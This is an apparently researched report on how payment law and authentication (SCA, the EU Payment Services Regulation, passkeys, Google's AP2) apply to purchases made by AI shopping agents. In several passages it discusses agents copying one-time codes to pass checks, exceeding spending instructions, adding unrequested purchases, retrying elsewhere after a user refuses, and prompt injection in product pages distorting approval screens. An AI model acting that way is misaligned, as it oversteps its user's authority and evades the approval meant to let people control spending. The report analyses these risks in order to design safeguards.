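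Other differences could make SCA look more effective than it is. The card figures combine purchases at tills with purchases online, where fraud was 13 times as common by value. Inserting a card and typing a PIN at a supermarket also counts as SCA, so such payments lower the SCA group's fraud rate for reasons that have little to do with online purchases. Fraudsters may also target payments without SCA, in which case the gap partly reflects fraud that SCA moved elsewhere rather than prevented. SCA can't be the whole explanation, because payments outside the EEA had much more fraud than comparable payments inside it, even when SCA was used.

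Comparing payments just below and just above a ceiling, say 240 and 260 euros at the same provider, would come closer to isolating the effect, but the published data do not break payments down by amount. The data also cover only three years, and the EBA and ECB warn against comparing editions of the report because providers revise their figures.

The statistics are also of limited use to an agent's user because they count only fraud, meaning payments by criminals and payments that criminals tricked someone into making. If an agent misreads a page and buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day from an honest airline, that is not fraud, so comparing the two groups cannot show whether SCA stops such purchases.

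### Payers who approve the fraud themselves

SCA, like 3DS, does little against fraudsters who persuade the genuine payer to pay. The EBA and ECB found that such manipulation accounted for 74% of the value of credit transfer fraud in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. That is nearly 1.9 billion of the 2.5 billion euros in total credit transfer fraud. Manipulation accounted for only about 9% of the value of online card payment fraud, because card criminals mostly use stolen details.

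Users bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% for card payments. The EBA and ECB think one reason users bear these losses may be that some providers treat every payment made with SCA as authorised by the user. Both say that successful authentication does not automatically mean the user authorised the payment.

Later figures suggest the problem is still growing. Credit transfer fraud in the euro area was about 15% higher by value in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier, while card fraud fell slightly, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026). In Ireland, scams in which the victim approves the payment now make up 45% of payment fraud by value, up from 35% in 2024, according to the country's central bank, cited in The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026).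 The euro-area figures do not separate deceived payers from stolen credentials, and the Irish ones cover a single country, but both are consistent with criminals shifting from stealing credentials to deceiving the people who hold them.

An agent makes this kind of fraud easier in one respect, because the criminal can deceive the agent and leave the user to approve the result. If the agent chooses a fake shop, the SCA prompt shows the correct amount and that shop's name. A user who trusts the agent to have checked the shop has little reason to refuse.

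### A marker of fraud risk

When it published the joint report, the EBA (2025) said that SCA remains effective against the types of fraud it was designed for. These are mostly cases in which someone other than the user tries to pay. According to the European Commission's opening recital, authentication should establish that the payer is "the legitimate user and therefore is giving consent for the transfer of funds". The inference from identity to consent is much weaker when software has chosen the goods.

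None of the four grounds for exemption from strong customer authentication (SCA) concerns what the user has agreed to. Buying a 600-euro coat that can be returned within 14 days requires SCA, but paying a 28-euro deposit on a 900-euro holiday flat may not, even if the deposit binds the user to pay the rest and the booking can't be cancelled.

An agent that waits for SCA before involving its user would therefore stop for the coat but might not stop for the flat. Its developer couldn't correct for this by learning the thresholds, because whether a prompt appears also depends on the issuer's recent fraud, what the user has bought since the last SCA and how cautious the issuer is. The agent can't see any of these.

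Authentication prompts may also become rarer as people use agents more, because the rules require providers to look for payments that depart from the user's normal behaviour. The first time an agent buys something from an unfamiliar server late at night, the issuer may well ask the user to authenticate. After six months of such purchases, they are part of the user's normal behaviour, so the issuer has less reason to ask about the next one, even if it is a mistake.

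Current law allows a better arrangement. Every exemption is optional, so an issuer could let customers choose SCA for every payment an agent starts, whatever the amount. The issuer would need a reliable way to recognise such payments, and shops outside the EEA could still charge a card without asking for authentication. The authentication prompt would still show only an amount and a payee, usually after the agent had clicked the order button. To catch the holiday flat, the developer would have to make the agent stop before that click.

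## How payment law treats a purchase made by an AI agent

Suppose a user tells an agent on Sunday to buy a certain pair of boots once the price drops to 120 euros. The price drops on Wednesday night, and the agent places the order while the user is asleep. The card issuer can skip strong customer authentication (SCA) if an exemption applies. If none does, either the issuer has to wake the user to authenticate the payment or Sunday's instruction has to be enough.

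Four arrangements might make Sunday's instruction enough. The issuer could authenticate the user once, when the user sets up the agent. The user could add the shop to a list of trusted beneficiaries. The issuer could let another company, such as a phone wallet operator, authenticate the user. Or the shop could treat the purchase as a merchant-initiated transaction, like a subscription renewal. PSD2 was written in 2015 without shopping agents in mind, so it is better to test these ideas against its planned successor.

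### The Payment Services Regulation and its timetable

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on the Payment Services Regulation (PSR) on 26 November 2025. The member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 22 April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council adopted its first-reading position on 29 October 2026, though The Paypers notes that Commission communications give the date as 28 October. Parliament's economic affairs committee has since backed the text by 45 votes to two, and the plenary vote is provisionally scheduled for 14 December 2026. Parliament can still amend or reject the regulation, but only with an absolute majority of its members.

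If Parliament approves it, the PSR enters into force 20 days after publication in the EU's Official Journal and applies 21 months later, except for two provisions on checking payees' names, which apply after 27 months. If it were published on 15 January 2027, its SCA rules would apply from early November 2028. Until the SCA rules apply, PSD2 governs the agent's purchase.

The wording and article numbers below come from the Council of the EU's compromise text of 17 April 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), unless the October position is named. The October position renumbers many articles. For example, it moves the definition of a merchant-initiated transaction from Article 3(56) to Article 3(67), but Berryman found no change in substance.

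### An order placed on the user's behalf

Under Article 85(1)(c), a payment provider must apply strong customer authentication when the payer "places a payment order for an electronic payment transaction". If an AI agent clicks the buy button instead of the user, a lawyer could argue that the payer placed no order.

The argument that SCA doesn't apply when an AI agent places the order is weak. The regulation defines a payment order as an instruction from a payer or a payee. Software is neither, so an order it places must be attributed to one of them, and the definition of a payment transaction expressly includes orders placed on the payer's behalf. Article 85 doesn't repeat the words "on his behalf", but if that omission excluded such orders, anyone could avoid SCA by having an assistant place the order.

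Payment initiation services are also a close precedent. These firms place a payment order at the user's request from an account the user holds with another provider, typically for a bank transfer to a shop. Article 86 still requires SCA tied to the amount and the payee, even though the user has asked the firm to pay. It would be odd if an unlicensed shopping agent could avoid a check that a licensed firm must go through.

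Some companies that run agents may count as payment initiation services. A company probably isn't one if its agent types a card number into a shop's checkout, but it seems much closer to the definition if the agent instructs the user's bank to transfer money. A company that met the definition would need authorisation as a payment provider and could not hold the user's funds at any point, or change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the payment. The bank could not demand SCA twice for the same payment, once to confirm it and once to start it.

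So the default answer for Wednesday's boots is that the issuer must authenticate the user again.

### Approving once, when the user sets up the agent

The PSR does require the issuer to apply SCA at one kind of set-up, when a user remotely orders the creation or replacement of a payment token (a stand-in for the card number). According to the recitals, the issuer should use this step to verify that the person is the rightful user of the card and to link the user and the token to the device.

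This authentication is in addition to the one required for each payment. Article 85(8) keeps dynamic linking for online payment orders, which ties the user's approval to a specific amount and payee. An instruction such as "buy waterproof boots for up to 120 euros" sets a maximum price but names no payee. However strongly the user authenticated on Sunday, the issuer could not have linked the approval to a shop the agent had not found yet.

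Under Article 85a, a payer's bank may make one or several recurring transfers without fresh SCA if the payee requests them under an agreement with the payer. That agreement must state the frequency and the amounts, or the circumstances in which the amounts can vary. The payer authenticates once, when telling the bank to carry out the arrangement, and no further action by the payer may be necessary. This could suit an agent buying weekly groceries from one supermarket, but not one searching across shops for boots. According to recital 109a, payers and payees should be able to use this arrangement from the day the regulation enters into force, without waiting the 21 months.

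### Trusted shops and spending limits

A trusted-beneficiary list would let the agent buy the boots without a prompt if the user had already listed the shop. Whether such lists remain in their present form depends on the European Banking Authority (EBA), which must send the Commission draft technical standards on exemptions within a year of the PSR's entry into force. The EBA may use the same criteria as for today's exemptions, and may also consider whether the payer is a consumer. The criteria do not include whether the user has delegated the task to an agent, but the EBA could perhaps justify an exemption for well-controlled agent payments because their fraud risk is low.

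The PSR's rules on spending limits may be more useful to people with shopping agents. Under Article 51, providers must offer users a spending limit for each means of payment and each payment instrument, per transaction or over a set period. The provider can't change the limit on its own initiative, and it must refuse any payment that would exceed it. If the issuer treats the agent's token as a separate payment instrument and the user limits it to 150 euros a week, the agent can't spend more than that with the token, even if it misreads a web page.

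An agent would also find it hard to raise the limit unnoticed. Raising a limit remotely requires SCA, and the increase takes effect only after four hours. The provider must notify the user immediately when someone requests the change and again when the delay ends. Users can shorten the delay or opt out of it, but that change also takes effect only after the existing delay. A spending limit does not stop the agent from buying the wrong boots for 120 euros, but the user sets it only once, it applies at every shop, and the issuer rather than the agent enforces it.

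### Two proofs of the same kind, and who checks them

The PSR mostly keeps SCA as it is under PSD2, with one new exception to the rule that the two proofs must be of different kinds. A provider may use two inherence proofs, meaning two things the user is, if it shows its national authority that they are fully independent and that the procedure is highly secure. Two passwords or two devices would still not qualify.

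A face scan and a fingerprint could therefore be enough together. The recitals also count "behavioural processes created by the body", which presumably include the way a person types or holds a phone. An agent operating the browser can't imitate these just by reading a message, but the issuer may also lose the signal, because the user is no longer typing. The EBA has 18 months from entry into force to publish guidelines on judging whether two such proofs are independent. If the regulation is published in mid-January 2027, the guidelines would be due in August 2028, three months before the rules apply.

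Another change may keep checks that an agent can pass, such as a code sent by message, in use for longer. Providers must offer more than one way to complete SCA and, in general, can't make it depend on a smartphone. This is meant to help people who are old, disabled or without suitable devices, but it also prevents banks from moving every customer to biometrics in an app.

In delegated authentication, the issuer relies on another company to carry out SCA. Under Article 87, the issuer must have an outsourcing agreement with any technical provider that supplies and verifies the proofs. The recitals apply this to phone wallets. The wallet operator may check the user's face or fingerprint, but the issuer remains fully liable if the operator fails to apply SCA. The issuer also has the right to audit the operator's security. The EBA will set further requirements for these agreements.

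When an issuer outsources authentication, the proofs must still come from the user. An agent that signs a payment with its own key proves that it is the same agent as before, which helps trace the purchase but doesn't authenticate the user. If the agent buys something while the user is asleep, a wallet operator acting for the issuer would still need the user's face or fingerprint.

An issuer could in principle outsource authentication to the agent's developer. The same company would then run both the agent and the checkpoint meant to restrain it. The issuer's audit right and liability give it reasons to be careful about such contracts, but the user can't easily see how careful it has been.

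### The purchase as a merchant-initiated transaction

Merchant-initiated transactions, which already fall outside the SCA requirement, are the most attractive route for someone who wants agents to buy without interruptions. PSD2 has no definition of them. The new one has these conditions:

1. The payer has given the payee a legal mandate to place the order for one payment or a series of payments.
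2. The mandate applies to a particular payment instrument, such as one card.
3. The mandate rests on an agreement between the payer and the payee for products or services.
4. The payment does not need a specific action by the payer beforehand to trigger it.

A phone bill meets all four conditions. The customer has a contract with the phone company, has allowed it to charge a card, and does nothing when the monthly bill arrives. Under Article 85(2), payments that the payee initiates can go through without SCA only if they happen "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

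Berryman argues that an agent's purchase fails this test, mainly because a customer who says "buy me this" has triggered the payment. He adds that the user typically gives permission to the agent, whereas the definition requires a mandate given to the merchant under an agreement with that merchant.

His point about the trigger is strongest when the user asks for one item and the agent buys it at once. It is weaker for Sunday's instruction, because the user did nothing on Wednesday and a price change set off the purchase. That resembles the phone bill, where the customer acts once and later events determine the charge. If "specific action" means something the payer does at about the time of the payment, the boot purchase might meet the fourth condition.

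They would still fail the first and the third, because the shop knew nothing of Sunday's instruction. The agent could try to fix this on Wednesday by opening an account at the shop and granting the legal mandate in the user's name. But setting up such a mandate remotely, with the payment provider involved, requires SCA, so the issuer would have to wake the user after all. The shop would also have to defend the difficult claim that the agent's acts count as the user's when it grants the mandate, but don't count as the user's involvement when it clicks Buy a moment later.

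Article 85(5) leaves a gap because it requires SCA for a remotely granted mandate only if the payment provider takes part in setting it up. A shop that recorded the mandate without the provider might argue that no one had to authenticate the user at any stage. The recitals, however, call for SCA when the payer sets up the initial mandate, without that condition, and warn more generally against circumventing SCA. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU regulation but can't override its articles, so the EBA or a court may eventually have to settle the point.

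In Berryman's view, the remaining option is a standing mandate to the merchant itself. A user could authenticate once when signing up, then let a supermarket charge their card for household goods. This fits the definition best if the supermarket's own software decides when to send more coffee. If the user's agent places every order, each order starts to look like the specific action that the fourth condition rules out. This option therefore suits a merchant's automatic refill service better than an agent that compares merchants.

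A user whose agent's purchases were processed as merchant-initiated payments would lose the authentication prompt and gain only limited refund rights. In August 2025, trade associations protested against a proposal to let payers reclaim any merchant-initiated payment within eight weeks without giving a reason, according to Vixio, a regulatory news service. The April text reserves that unconditional right for direct debits. PSD2 does allow a refund when the payer's authorisation did not state the exact amount and the charge was higher than the payer could reasonably have expected. That could help a user whose agent spent 300 euros instead of 120, but not one whose agent bought the wrong size for 120 euros.

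The PSR also narrows the rule for telephone orders by requiring the payer to place the order by means "other than the use of electronic platforms or devices". An agent that phones a restaurant and reads out the user's card number is arguably an electronic platform, even if the restaurant only hears a voice. Even if the call did qualify as a telephone order, the payer's provider would still have to carry out checks that allow some form of authentication.

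### When the authentication was valid and the purchase was wrong

Under the PSR, the user's position depends mostly on whether the payment was authorised, and a valid authentication doesn't settle that.

In the simplest case, the agent chooses boots two sizes too small, and the user approves the payment with a fingerprint after seeing the amount and the shop's name. The user has consented to the payment, so the issuer owes no refund. The user can usually return the boots under the right of withdrawal. If a purchase can't be returned, such as a hotel room for fixed dates, the user bears the loss unless they have a claim against the company that runs the agent. That claim depends largely on the company's terms of service.

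If the agent passes the authentication itself, for instance by copying a code from the user's inbox, the user has a better argument that the payment was unauthorised. Article 49(1a) adds an explicit rule to EU law that a payment is unauthorised if a third party starts or changes it without the user's consent. The drafters evidently had criminals with stolen credentials in mind, but an agent that spends 180 euros when told to spend at most 120 has arguably also acted without consent, at least for that purchase. The issuer would reply that the user consented by giving the agent the means to pay, which is also arguable.

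The new text favours the user more than PSD2 does on the burden of proof. PSD2 requires the issuer to prove authentication, whereas Article 55 of the new text requires it to prove that the payment was *authorised*. Before rejecting the claim, the issuer must also invite the user to describe the events that led to the payment. A user who still has the original instruction to the agent could offer it as evidence.

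A user who was grossly negligent can still bear the loss. Users must take all reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe and must follow the issuer's terms for the card. Someone who lets an agent read one-time codes may have breached both duties, especially if the terms forbid it. An issuer with justified reasons to suspect gross negligence has 15 business days, rather than until the next business day, to refund the money or explain its refusal. It must support its accusation with evidence.

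The new refund for deceived consumers will seldom help people who buy through agents. Under Article 59, it covers consumers whom a fraudster manipulated while posing as their own payment provider, through communication channels attributed to that provider. A fake shop that persuades an agent it sells cheap boots has not impersonated the payment provider, and it has deceived the agent rather than the consumer.

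Successful strong customer authentication generally shifts the fraud loss from the merchant to the issuer. According to *Chargebacks*, an article by the payments consultant Mekkaoui, the disputes that remain in Europe mostly involve genuine customers who authenticated the payment and received the goods. The issuer then has to judge the customer's intent from evidence such as the device used, earlier undisputed purchases and proof of delivery.

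Agents make evidence from past purchases harder to interpret. Mekkaoui describes a Visa rule under which a merchant can defeat a fraud dispute by showing earlier undisputed purchases that share details such as the device or internet address. An agent that has bought coffee from the same merchant ten times from the same server creates such a record. If it then orders a 900-euro espresso machine without being asked, the coffee purchases may count against the user, even though they show only that the same agent has bought from the merchant before.

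### Different losses in the United Kingdom and the United States

The PSR won't apply in the United Kingdom, which still has its own version of PSD2, the Payment Services Regulations 2017. Like current EU law, these regulations distinguish authentication from consent and require prompt refunds of unauthorised payments. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a credit card issuer is also liable alongside the seller for a breach of contract or a misrepresentation when the item costs more than 100 pounds and no more than 30,000 pounds.

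Section 75 helps the user if the shop sends the wrong boots, but not if it sends exactly what the agent ordered. It may also not apply if the company running the agent buys the goods itself and resells them to the user, because the law requires a particular link between the cardholder, the issuer and the seller. Users can't tell from a chat window whether they are buying from the shop or from that company.

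British payers also have a broader right than the PSR offers if a fraudster tricks them into making a domestic bank transfer. Since October 2024, payment firms have generally had to reimburse such victims up to 85,000 pounds, even if the fraudster did not pose as the victim's bank. The scheme excludes card payments and ordinary disputes with genuine sellers. The rules are written for human victims, and it is uncertain how a firm should treat a claim in which the fraudster deceived only the agent.

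In the United States, where no general law requires SCA, the user's rights differ between debit and credit cards. For debit cards and bank transfers, Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one made by a person without actual authority from the consumer, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access. Under the official commentary, if that person is a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable for the transfers until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission.

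That rule would be harsh if applied to agents. A user who gives an agent a debit card number and a limit of 120 dollars could be liable for a purchase of 600 dollars. The regulation's definition of a "person" covers people and organisations but not agents, so the user might argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The bank could answer that the user gave the card to the company running the agent, or that the user made the payment with the agent as a tool, like a web browser. For now, a user who has stopped trusting an agent would do well to tell the bank as well as switch the agent off.

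American credit card users have more protection. Regulation Z limits their liability for unauthorised use to 50 dollars, but use by anyone with actual, implied or apparent authority does not count as unauthorised, and an agent holding the card with the user's permission will often seem to have that authority. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. As in Britain, this right covers the seller's mistakes but not the agent's.

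Consumers assume they will be protected whatever happens, while merchants think the agent's provider should be liable, according to Karen Webster, the chief executive of PYMNTS, in a conversation with a Mastercard executive (PYMNTS, *Mastercard*, 2026). Card and payment rules divide losses mainly between the user, the payment firms and the merchant. A user or merchant who wants the agent's provider to bear the loss will usually have to rely on contract or consumer law, unless the provider is itself a payment firm or has agreed to pay.

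## Fingerprint, face and passkey approval on the user's device

An agent that can read its user's messages can copy a one-time code, but it can't produce the user's fingerprint or face. An issuer or shop that wants the user's personal approval can therefore ask for a scan through a phone wallet such as Apple Pay or Google Pay, the bank's own app, or a passkey (a cryptographic key that replaces a password). Together, the device and the scan can supply the two proofs that strong customer authentication (SCA) requires.

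### From the scan to the issuer

The phone or laptop compares the finger or face with a record that the owner stored on it earlier. If they match, the device unlocks a secret key that produces a signature or one-time code, which the issuer can verify. The issuer never receives the fingerprint and learns only that someone the device recognises gave the approval. That person could be a partner who has added a fingerprint to the same phone.

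According to Apple, an Apple Pay user makes a physical gesture that goes directly to the Secure Enclave, a security processor separate from the one that runs apps. An agent running as ordinary software on the phone should therefore not be able to fake that gesture. The Secure Enclave then sends the payment chip a signed message containing the authentication method and the type of payment, contactless or in-app. The chip computes a one-time code from a transaction counter and a key that the card network, the issuer or both also hold.

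Apple lists other data that may go into the code, such as a value that prevents reuse, but does not mention the amount or the payee. The list is not exhaustive, and the inputs vary between card schemes. A shop's app can also have the chip sign an order number, which the shop checks afterwards. This ties the approval to one order, even if the user has not seen what the order contains.

Google Pay can work in much the same way, using a payment token on an Android phone that the user unlocks. It can also give the shop a card number saved in the user's Google account, and in that case the issuer may still ask for a 3DS challenge.

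*Transaction Authorization Pitfalls*, by the software security testing company SecuRing, reports that most of the financial apps the company tested let customers use a fingerprint or face scan instead of a PIN. These apps leave the scan to the phone and accept its result.

### Passkeys and Secure Payment Confirmation

A passkey consists of two linked keys. The website holds the public key, and the private key stays on the user's device or syncs between the user's devices. When the user signs in, the website sends a random value, and the device signs it after the user scans a fingerprint or face or enters a PIN. According to CADE's *W3C advances Web Authentication Level 3 for stronger browser-based sign-ins* (2026), each passkey works only for the website or service that created it. A fake shop can't use a customer's bank passkey to sign in to the bank.

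Signing in does not show that the user approved a particular payment. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft from the body that maintains web standards, adds the payment details to what the device signs:

1. The customer presses Pay, and the shop contacts the issuer.
2. If the issuer wants to verify the customer, it sends the shop a random value and the identifiers of the customer's passkeys.
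3. The shop passes these to the browser, along with the total, a description of the card, and the payee's name, web address or both.
4. The browser shows the details in its own window, which code on the shop's page can't bypass. The customer accepts and scans a finger or face.
5. The device signs the details and the random value. The shop forwards the signature to the issuer, which compares the signed details with the payment it has been asked to approve.

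The comparison in step 5 is essential because the shop supplies the details that the customer sees. In W3C's example, a dishonest shop tells the bank that the purchase costs 100 dollars and tells the browser that it costs 1 dollar. The customer's signature then covers 1 dollar. The bank can catch the difference by comparing the two amounts, but would miss it if it checked only whether the signature was genuine.

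Browser support for this method is still limited. Web Platform DX's *Secure payment confirmation* lists support in Chrome and Edge but not in Firefox or Safari. Where the method is available, it can serve as the 3DS challenge. According to Ravelin's *3D Secure Integration*, the issuer's access control server checks the signature and, if it is correct, completes the challenge.

### What the approval screens show

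The screens differ in design, but most concentrate on the money:

| Approval | Details for the user to check | Who supplies them |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Pay | Amount, merchant, card, contact and delivery details | Mostly the shop or app |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | Total, payee, card | The shop, with a later check by the issuer |
| Confirmation by a payment provider (StraitsX) | Account to be debited, amount, recipient | The provider |
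| Code sent by text message for a bank transfer | Amount, recipient's account number | The bank |

StraitsX, a payment provider, promises users enough information to identify the recipient, but a phone number or account number alone may meet its minimum requirement. Secure Payment Confirmation has signed fields for logos, but none for the item, its size, the delivery date or the cancellation rules.

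One scan can also cover several contracts. Apple lets a travel seller put a flight, a hire car and a hotel on one payment sheet, with a separate amount for each merchant. The traveller approves all three together, even if only the hotel allows free cancellation.

Apple Pay gives an app the payment details and full address only after the customer approves the payment, so the shop can't normally complete the order first. Before the scan, the app receives only the customer's town, state and postcode, to work out the delivery cost. With Secure Payment Confirmation, the customer has already pressed Pay when the window appears, so the scan can come too late, as a 3DS challenge can.

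### Agents in a remote browser

Some agents run in a browser on their developer's server instead of on the user's device. The server has no sensor that the user can touch, and normally no copy of the user's keys. Secure Payment Confirmation requires the device that runs the browser to verify the user itself, and it accepts only passkeys available on that device. Apple lets a customer start a purchase on a Mac and approve it on an iPhone or Apple Watch, but the devices must use the same iCloud account and be within Bluetooth range of each other, which rules out a server in a data centre.

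If Secure Payment Confirmation is unavailable, the purchase may still go ahead, because W3C advises shops to fall back on traditional authentication methods. The user then has to act if the issuer asks for approval in its app, but may not have to if it sends a code by text message.

If a user signs the remote browser in to the account that stores their synced passkeys, a usable copy might reach the server. W3C notes that some regulatory regimes may not accept a synced passkey as proof that the user holds a device. It has therefore added a second key, which the browser creates and keeps on one device. An issuer that checks this key and doesn't recognize it can tell that the payment came from a new device.

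An agent on the user's own laptop can open the approval window, but it still needs the user to touch the sensor.

### When the scan no longer protects the user

Users can often enter a passcode instead of scanning their face or fingerprint. Apple accepts the device passcode at any time, and offers it automatically after two failed face matches or three failed fingerprint matches. Anyone who knows the passcode can therefore approve a payment. An agent that controls a laptop and has its password might also be able to, if the system accepts simulated typing.

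Once the wearer has unlocked an Apple Watch with the passcode, they can pay by double-clicking the side button, and the watch doesn't check again who is pressing it. Software running elsewhere can't press the button, but the wearer can press it without much thought.

A passkey can be only as trustworthy as the identity check made before it is registered. In W3C's example, the bank confirms a customer's identity with a texted code and then invites the customer to register for passkey payments. Anyone else who could read that text might register their own key, and the bank would accept its signatures from then on.

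W3C also defines a test mode, in which the browser skips the confirmation window and acts as if the user had read and accepted the details. Developers need this to test checkouts, and the browser is supposed to first check that it is running under automation. But some agents control browsers through automation tools, and none of the signed payment fields records whether the test mode was on. The device would still require a scan, so a user could touch the sensor without having seen the amount.

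One approval can also cover later payments. Apple offers merchant tokens for subscriptions, instalments and automatic reloads of a card balance. If a user approves a 25-euro reload whenever a coffee shop balance falls below 10 euros, an agent that orders coffee from that balance can trigger repeated reloads without another scan. Because the tokens are not tied to a particular device, the payments can continue even after the user removes the card from the phone.

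### Do people notice a changed payment?

The direct measurements come from online banking and are old. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) asked people to act as customers of a simulated bank. Participants confirmed transfers by copying a code from a text message that also gave the transfer details. In some transfers, the researchers changed the recipient's account number, as malware on a customer's computer might.

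The attacks succeeded 21% of the time when half or more of the digits were wrong, and 61% of the time when only one digit in eight was wrong. The university's announcement, *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), omits the number of participants, so the precision of these figures is hard to judge. Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang later argued in *Display Security for Online Transactions* (2010) that checking details is bearable once but tedious when repeated, and that the tedium can make users stop caring.

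In a more realistic set-up, Haupert and Gabert (2019, *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*) asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices, using the same authentication method as at their own bank. For the second invoice, the researchers secretly replaced the recipient's account number and showed the false number on the confirmation page. Most participants did not verify their transactions at all. Many others compared the details on their second device with the false ones on the screen instead of with the invoice.

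Someone who shops through an agent could approve a payment to the wrong shop even after checking the approval prompt against the agent's summary, because both name whichever shop the agent picked. Only comparing the prompt with the original request could reveal the error, and that doesn't help if the request was for "waterproof boots" with no shop specified.

These rates do not carry over directly to shopping. A price and a familiar name are easier to check than an account number, so people may notice more errors in a shopping prompt. But approving with a fingerprint takes a second and requires no reading, while copying a code at least makes people open the message with the details.

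*To Pay or Not to Pay?* (2026) reports interviews with 46 people in India, who responded to genuine and fraudulent requests in apps for the country's instant payment system. Their decisions depended partly on whether they trusted the recipient and felt that the payment was necessary. A user who has just asked an agent to buy boots expects a payment request, so they have less reason to suspect one.

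### Approving what an agent asks for

In the most relevant recent experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants who did not work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount.

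One group had to decide on every action, and its members spent about eight seconds on each decision. They approved 96 of 238 unrequested actions, or 40%. Most of them allowed a harmless call to the airport, but 12 of 34 people accepted travel insurance for $12, and 11 accepted a lounge pass for $25.

In a second group, an AI model let the routine actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants saw fewer prompts and spent about 12 seconds on each, yet they approved 46% of the unrequested actions. A third group first set standing rules, and 31 of its 35 members chose "ask" for spending money. When asked, they approved the insurance and the lounge pass 61% of the time. This group is harder to compare with the others because its members saw prompts only when their own rules required them. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

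The results need some caution because this is a single-author preprint by Yan, no real money was at stake, and some participants may have approved the insurance because they wanted it, not by mistake. Still, the prompts in the experiment were more informative than a payment prompt because they named the lounge pass and its price. If an agent added the pass to a 300-dollar flight, a payment prompt might show only the airline and 325 dollars, and the user would have to remember the fare to notice the addition.

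People catch some of an agent's mistakes. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that participants who supervised a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks. However, some looked only at the item the agent had picked. One accepted a pack of bin bags and realised only on returning to the website that the bags might be too small. A payment prompt would not have indicated their size.

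Evidence from other kinds of agents suggests that frequent prompts lose their effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files and linked 105 of the reports to user review. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. Shoppers face far fewer prompts than programmers, so prompt fatigue may be a smaller problem for them, at least until agents make many small purchases a day.

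An agent may keep trying after the user refuses a prompt. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and then watched the agent try another approach. A shopping agent whose user declines a fingerprint request could likewise try another shop, or use a card saved with a merchant that doesn't require a scan.

In W3C's account of a successful payment, the bank verifies the signature and then knows that the user is valid, what the browser displayed and that the user consented. The first two conclusions are reasonable if nobody else can unlock the device and the browser worked as intended. The experiments give good reason to doubt the conclusion about consent. A valid approval is strong evidence that the user was present but much weaker evidence that they read the screen.

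## Google's Agent Payments Protocol: signing a cart or signing limits

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) shows the user the goods as well as the amount and payee that most payment prompts show. The user signs a mandate for a particular order or, if they will be away, one that sets limits on the agent's orders. The user can also sign on a phone while the agent runs on a remote server, which Secure Payment Confirmation does not allow.

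### From version 0.1 to version 0.2

Google announced version 0.1 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025, together with more than 60 other companies. It had three mandates. According to IBM's *AI gets a wallet*, a request such as "Find me a pair of white shoes" became an Intent Mandate. The user's approval of a particular pair became a Cart Mandate, which recorded the exact item and price, and a Payment Mandate followed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that AP2 always required the intent and cart approvals, but also that it allowed fully automated purchases. For those, the user set detailed rules in the Intent Mandate and the agent later generated the Cart Mandate with nobody present, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

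Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, when Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for its work on passkeys. Google presented "Human Not Present" payments as a critical update, though version 0.1 already allowed unattended purchases. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that 0.2 is a pre-release version, so the details may change.

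The new version has two mandates, and each can be open or closed:

| Mandate | Open: signed before a purchase exists | Closed: covers one finished purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate, for the merchant | Acceptable items and shops | The merchant's signed order |
| Payment Mandate, for the payment firms | Spending limits, allowed payees and cards | Amount, payee and card |

According to IBM, version 0.1 kept a signed record of what the user had asked for. Under version 0.2, a user who is present signs only the closed mandates, so if the agent mishears "size 43", there is no signed request to compare with the order.

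### Five roles, and one screen without a language model

The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent searches, fills the basket and places the order. The merchant sells the goods and signs the order. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for a particular purchase. The merchant payment processor handles the payment for the merchant. The Trusted Surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate. The card network and the issuer still process the payment as usual.

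The Trusted Surface is the only role that must not use a language model. The specification expects the shopping agent to use one and allows merchants, processors and credential providers to do so. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* bases the ban on the assumption that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message gives a model instructions that did not come from its user. It therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker.

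If a language model drew the approval screen, a shop's product description might cause it to display 12 euros instead of 120, or to report an approval that the user never gave. Ordinary code can have bugs, but it isn't vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. For the same reason, all checks on mandates must run in ordinary code, even at a merchant that uses a language model to deal with customers.

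The rule restricts the kind of software but not who runs it. A Trusted Surface can be the issuer's app, a wallet, a browser or the phone's operating system. It can also be part of the shopping agent's own app. One company may take on all five roles in the protocol.

### Approving a finished order

Suppose a user asks an agent for red running shoes in size 43 and stays nearby to approve the purchase. Under AP2, the purchase would go like this:

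1. The agent fills a basket at the shop. The merchant turns it into a checkout, a document that lists the shoes and the total of 120 euros, and signs it.
2. The agent chooses one of the cards that the credential provider offers.
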